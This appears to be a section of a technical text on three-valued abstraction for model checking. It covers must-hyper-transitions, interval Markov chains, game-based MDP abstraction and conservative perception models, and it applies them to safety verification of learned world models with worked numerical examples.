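A split always makes labels more definite, but it can turn must-transitions into may-transitions. Nejati, Gurfinkel and Chechik illustrate this in *Stuttering Abstraction for Model Checking* with a program whose variable x starts out positive. The program first adds 5 to x if x is above 5, and adds 10 otherwise. It then enters an endless loop that sets x to −1 if x is odd and adds 1 if x is even. The question is whether x can ever become zero or negative, and it always does within two rounds of the loop.

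The initial finite model records only the program's position and whether x is positive. Every start state leads into the loop with x still positive, so that step is a must-transition. But only odd numbers drop below zero in one round, so the next step is a may-transition and the verdict is unknown.

Adding the predicate "x is odd" makes the steps inside the loop certain, but it also splits the state where the program enters the loop. Whether an odd x is still odd at that point depends on whether it was above 5, so the must-transition into the loop becomes two may-transitions. The verdict remains unknown, and another requirement, that some run enters the loop with x positive, changes from true to unknown because proving it requires a must-transition. Adding a third predicate, "x is above 5", settles the verdict.

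Shoham solves this problem with *must-hyper-transitions*, which lead from an abstract state to a set of abstract states. Such a transition exists if every member of the first state can move to a member of at least one state in the set. In the example, each start state has a must-hyper-transition to the pair "odd" and "even". Both lead to −1, so the verdict is true without the third predicate. With hyper-transitions, refinement never loses a definite answer. There can be exponentially many hyper-transitions, so Shoham adds them gradually.

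Nejati and colleagues instead relax the condition for a must-transition from A to B, requiring only that every member of A can reach some member of B in finitely many steps, staying in A until then. All positive numbers in the loop reach −1 in one or two rounds, so the initial model, with three abstract states, already gives the right answer. In the variant of the six-state system, the relaxed rule gives {s3, s4} a must-transition to {s5}, because s3 can reach s5 through s4. The checker can then report the violation one split earlier. Results obtained with this rule are not valid for requirements that contain *next*.

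The relaxed rule can succeed even where ordinary refinement never ends. Suppose a program repeatedly subtracts 1 from a positive number x that has no upper limit. No finite list of predicates gives an ordinary three-valued proof that x can reach zero, but the relaxed rule can prove it with only two abstract states, "positive" and "not positive".

### Three-valued checking of a learned world model

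These definitions can apply to a learned world model whose dynamics network predicts a single next latent state. As in the earlier constructions, a cell gets a may-transition to every cell that overlaps the computed region of its successors. If the region lies entirely inside one cell, the transition to that cell is also a must-transition.

With a fine grid, the region containing a cell's successors will often overlap several cells, so ordinary must-transitions will be rare. But there is always a must-hyper-transition from the cell to the set of overlapped cells, because every latent state in the cell has exactly one successor, which must lie in one of them. This is enough to prove a violation if every path through the overlapped cells leads to a definitely unsafe cell.

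Reed and colleagues' "no" cells show why optimistic labels are useful. The method labels doubtful cells cautiously, so a "no" doesn't prove that runs from the cell will fail, and many simulated runs from "no" cells reached the goal safely. If every abstract run from a cell also violated the requirement under optimistic labels, every real run from that cell would violate it too, provided the method's other assumptions hold. The "no" cells that don't meet this condition would belong in the "unknown" set.

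Labels from a classifier can also have three values. The builder can choose two thresholds and label a latent state unsafe if the classifier's score is above the higher one, not unsafe if it is below the lower one, and unknown if it is in between. The logic then handles the unknown labels soundly, but a definite label is only as reliable as the classifier. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Incomplete Models* (2017) adds unknown labels to Markov chains, where the requirement may concern the probability of becoming unsafe.

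The builder can also use the cause of an unknown verdict to decide what to do next. If a cell crosses the label boundary w · z + b = 0, splitting it along that boundary makes the label definite. If the cause is a may-transition into the unsafe region, the builder can split the cell by whether w · f(z) + b is at least 0. Latent space is infinite, so Shoham's termination result does not apply, and the splitting may go on forever. If the encoder maps safe and unsafe situations to the same latent state, no split can separate them, and the verdict remains unknown unless the requirement doesn't depend on that state.

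## What can be said about probabilities when labels are mixed or uncertain?

When a finite model includes mixed states, it gives an interval for the probability of ending up unsafe instead of a single number. Suppose a run ends with probability 0.90 in an abstract state whose members are all safe, with probability 0.06 in a mixed state, and with probability 0.04 in a state whose members are all unsafe. The runs that end in the mixed state might all be at safe members, all at unsafe members, or some at each. The probability of ending up unsafe is therefore between 0.04 and 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10.

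This interval settles some requirements and leaves others open:

- "The probability is at most 0.12" is true, because even the upper end is below the limit.
- "The probability is at most 0.03" is false, because the lower end is already above the limit.
- "The probability is at most 0.05" is unknown, because the limit falls inside the interval.

Fecher, Leucker and Wolf (2006), in *Don’t Know in Probabilistic Systems*, build this rule into a three-valued version of the probabilistic logic PCTL. Their method counts only definitely unsafe runs for the lower end of the interval and adds runs that may be unsafe for the upper end. A builder who gave the mixed state a single label would get only one end, 0.10 under the union rule or 0.04 under the intersection rule, and might mistake it for the exact answer.

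A mixed state adds less uncertainty if runs only pass through it. Suppose half the runs that enter the mixed state go on to the unsafe state and the other half to the safe one. The first half are unsafe whatever happened in the mixed state, so the lower end rises to 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07. The upper end stays at 0.10.

### Interval transition probabilities

Merging states also makes the transition probabilities uncertain, because the members of an abstract state A may have different probabilities of moving into another abstract state B. Fecher and colleagues replace the single probability with an interval from the smallest to the largest probability of moving into B from any member of A. The lower and upper ends play the same roles as must-transitions and may-transitions, respectively, in a model without probabilities.

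Such intervals can be too wide to use even when no state is mixed. Take the variant of the six-state system, and let s3 move back to s1 with probability 0.9 and on to s4 with probability 0.1. Each trip round the loop carries a 10% risk of leaving it for s4 and then the unsafe state s5, so a run becomes unsafe eventually with probability 1. If the builder merges s3 and s4, the intervals are:

| Move from {s3, s4} to | From s3 | From s4 | Interval |
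|---|---|---|---|
| {s1} | 0.9 | 0 | 0 to 0.9 |
| {s3, s4} | 0.1 | 0 | 0 to 0.1 |
| {s5} | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |

The checker has to allow for runs that use s3's probabilities on every visit, and in the finite model those runs never reach {s5}. It also has to allow for runs that use s4's probabilities, so it returns the interval from 0 to 1, which rules out no probability. Splitting s3 and s4 into separate states gives the exact probability.

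To compute bounds, the checker repeatedly updates an estimate for each abstract state. Suppose a state can move to X, Y or Z, whose current estimates of becoming unsafe are 0, 0.5 and 1. The transition intervals are 0.5 to 0.8 for X, 0.1 to 0.4 for Y and 0.1 to 0.2 for Z. The lower ends add up to 0.7, which leaves 0.3 to distribute:

- For the lower bound, all of the 0.3 goes to X, the safest successor. The new estimate is 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.15.
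- For the upper bound, 0.1 goes to Z, which is then full, and 0.2 goes to Y. The new estimate is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.35.

Fecher and colleagues prove that only these extreme distributions matter for the bounds. A state with k successors can have up to k! of them (about 3.6 million when k = 10), but this method finds the right one by sorting the successors.

The requirement that probabilities add up to 1 also makes the bounds tighter. In one of the paper's examples, a state has three possible successors. It moves to the first with probability at most 0.01, so it moves to one of the other two with probability at least 0.99. Adding the lower ends of the intervals for those two would give a lower bound of only 0, because both intervals start at 0.

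Intervals still discard information about which probabilities occur together. Suppose one member moves to four successors with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and another moves to them with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If the first and third successors are unsafe, the probability of an unsafe next state is 0.6 for the first member and 0.4 for the second. But the intervals also allow 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, which gives 0.7, so the checker can't prove that the probability is at most 0.6. Storing both distributions would let the checker prove this, but memory use would grow as more members join the abstract state.

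Any definite verdict on the interval model also holds for the original Markov chain. Unlike the average distance bounds for latent MDPs, the intervals cover every member of an abstract state, including members that the agent rarely visits. *Three-Valued Abstraction for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (Katoen, Klink and colleagues, 2007) extends the result to systems that stay in each state for a random length of time. The method first adds transitions from states to themselves so that every state has the same average waiting time. As a result, only the transition probabilities need intervals.

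However, refinement cannot settle every requirement. Huth, Piterman and Wagner show in *Three-Valued Abstractions of Markov Chains* that a Markov chain can satisfy a PCTL formula even though no finite three-valued abstraction of the chain proves it.

### The system's choices and the abstraction's choices

A Markov chain has no actions, so it suits a world model with a fixed policy. If the policy is still open, the model is a Markov decision process, and the probability of becoming unsafe ranges from a minimum under the best policy to a maximum under the worst. In the original system, only the agent's choice of action is open. The finite model also leaves open which of the original states in an abstract state the run has reached.

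In *Game-based Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker separate these choices by giving them to different players in a game. At each abstract state, one player picks a member, and the other then picks an action available there. Solving the game gives a lower and an upper bound on the minimum probability, and another pair of bounds on the maximum.

For example, suppose an abstract state has two members, x and y. Turning left leads to an unsafe state with probability 0.1 from x and 0.9 from y, and turning right does so with the probabilities swapped. Whichever member the first player picks, the best action has a risk of 0.1 and the worst a risk of 0.9. The game therefore gives exactly 0.1 for the minimum risk and 0.9 for the maximum. If a single player made both choices, we could conclude only that both values lie between 0.1 and 0.9.

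The minimum of 0.1 assumes that the agent can tell x from y. A policy based only on the abstract state has to choose an action before it is clear whether the run is at x or y, and a policy that always turns left has a risk of 0.9 if the run is at y. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2023) takes this more cautious approach, in which the policy chooses first. Its policy picks an action for each region of a continuous state space, and the guarantee covers every probability in the transition intervals. The intervals are computed from samples of the system's noise and contain the true probabilities with a confidence that the user sets.

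Kwiatkowska and colleagues assume that the target states form their own abstract state, so no abstract state mixes target and non-target states. A builder whose model has mixed states can solve the game twice. Counting only the definitely unsafe states as the target gives the lower bounds, and counting the mixed states as well gives the upper bounds.

If the bounds are too far apart, the builder can refine the partition. *A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2010) develops this into a method. *Modal Stochastic Games* (Katoen and Sher) gives up some precision for a smaller game by marking transitions as possible or required. In one of its examples, the game shrinks from 13 states to 10, and the bounds on a maximum probability widen from [0.75, 1] to [0.5, 1].

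### Why the unsafe share of a cell is not a probability

It is tempting to replace a mixed label with a probability. If 10% of a cell's volume is unsafe, the builder might say that each visit to the cell is unsafe with probability 0.1. For a run that visits the cell 20 times, treating the visits as independent draws gives

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

But the volume of the unsafe part does not determine how often runs enter it. The true probability depends on how the run moves within the cell:

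- If the run stays at one unknown point, it is unsafe with probability 0 or 1, depending on the point. Even if the point was drawn uniformly from the cell, the probability is 10% after one visit and still 10% after 20.
- If the run moves across the cell by a tenth of its width at each visit and starts again at the other side, and the unsafe part is a strip of that width, the run is certain to be unsafe within ten visits.
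- If the dynamics steer every run away from the unsafe part, the probability is 0.

The 88% figure can be too high or too low, so it isn't a cautious estimate. Without further information, the only sound probability interval for runs that visit the cell is 0 to 1.

The calculation would be correct if each visit were unsafe with probability 0.1 regardless of what had happened before. A weaker assumption is enough for a bound. If the probability of an unsafe state at the next step is at most q from every possible current state, then the probability of becoming unsafe within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. The builder can sometimes get such a q from the noise in the learned dynamics, by splitting the mixed cell along its label boundary and computing the largest probability of moving into the unsafe part from any latent state. With q = 0.001, the bound over 20 steps is about 2%.

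Sometimes the builder knows the overall probability q that each visit is unsafe but not how the visits depend on one another. The probability of at least one unsafe visit in n is then between q and the smaller of nq and 1. For 20 visits and q = 0.001, the range is 0.1% to 2%, and its upper end is barely above the 1.98% that independence would give. For 20 visits and q = 0.1, the range is 10% to 100%.

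### Models with a probability distribution over labels

Some models assign probabilities to the labels themselves. *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments* (Taheri and Aksaray, 2025) considers a robot that knows the layout of a grid but not which cells contain, say, a pick-up point. In its *probabilistically labelled* decision process, each state x has a fixed but unknown true label and a distribution p(x, l) over its possible labels l. When the robot's sensors reach x, the probability of the true label becomes 1 and the rest become 0.

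An earlier model by Guo and Zavlanos uses similar distributions, but its labels appear and disappear over time. This difference matters when a robot decides whether to wait. If a pick-up point appears in a cell with probability 0.1 at each step, independently of earlier steps, waiting for 20 steps succeeds with probability 88%. If the label is fixed and the cell has no pick-up point, waiting never succeeds.

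Taheri and Aksaray compared the two approaches on 500 random maps of six by six cells, where the robot had to visit a pick-up point and then a delivery point:

| Method | Maps completed | Mean path length |
|---|---|---|
| Taheri and Aksaray | 500 | 9.75 |
| Earlier method, planned once | 139 | 6 |
| Earlier method with updates and replanning | 500 | 10.67 |

The original version of the earlier method has short paths because they come only from the maps it could complete. Updating the labels removed the deadlocks, and the updated version had a median path length of 8.5, against 9 for the new method.

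Taheri and Aksaray prove that their robot always completes its task under two assumptions: the sensors correctly report the labels of the robot's own cell and at least the neighbouring ones, and at every point some policy has a non-zero chance of success. The robot then either finishes or learns another label, and there are only finitely many labels to learn. The guarantee doesn't depend on accurate probabilities. In fact, the planner draws a new label whenever a simulated path returns to an unseen cell, so its forecasts contain the independence error until the sensors correct them.

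The update rule would be unsound for a mixed state because the state's label can change between visits, as in the blinking lamp example.

In *Integrated Control and Active Perception in POMDPs for Temporal Logic Tasks*, Shi, Dorothy and Fu (2025) use a model where every state has a known label but the agent can't observe the state directly. The agent chooses actions partly to find out whether an event, such as an intrusion, has occurred. Such a model handles repeated visits correctly because the hidden state persists. For a run that stays at one uniformly drawn point of the cell, it would give a probability of 10% after any number of visits.

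### Conservative perception models

Probabilities estimated from data need a margin for error. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, study a car that approaches a stationary obstacle and brakes when a neural network detects it. The probability of detection depends on the distance, and the method models it in three steps:

1. Divide the distances into bins.
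2. In each bin, count how often the network detected the obstacle, and compute a confidence interval for the probability of detection.
3. Fit a smooth curve to all the data, and widen each interval at both ends by the amount the curve changes within the bin.

The third step is needed because the confidence interval covers only the average over a bin, and detection may be less likely at the bin's far end. If the confidence interval is 0.87 to 0.93 and the curve changes by 0.05 across the bin, the model uses 0.82 to 0.98. Wider bins contain more data, which narrows the confidence interval, but the curve changes more within them.

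These intervals and a cautious model of the car and its brakes together form an interval Markov decision process, from which a model checker computes bounds on the probability of avoiding a collision. With 40 bins, an overall confidence of 95% requires 99.875% confidence in each bin, so that the chances of error add up to at most 5%.

Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA with YOLO11, a widely used object detector. They built the model from 181,000 detection results and then ran the braking system 500 times, starting from a distance of 50 metres and a speed of 20 metres per second. The car crashed 330 times, so the true probability of a collision is between 62% and 70% with 95% confidence. The method's bounds included this whole range for every bin width they tried, but were very loose when the bins were wide. Without the widening step, the bounds were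 valid only for small bins. A model that used the observed detection rates as exact probabilities was wrong for every bin width.

The guarantee assumes that the fitted curve changes at least as much within each bin as the true probability of detection does. Cleaveland and colleagues report that this largely held in their tests but leave a theoretical justification to future work. The proof also assumes that the probability of detection at a given distance doesn't depend on what the network detected earlier. Fog that lasts for the whole approach would violate this assumption, because a car that misses the obstacle once would be more likely to miss it again.

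The same problem arises if a builder uses this method for a classifier that labels latent states "unsafe". A deterministic classifier always gives the same latent state the same label. If it is wrong on 1% of a cell, a run that stays at one point in the cell gets the wrong label either on every visit or never. Unless the dynamics justify a probability for each visit, the builder has to treat the cell as mixed.
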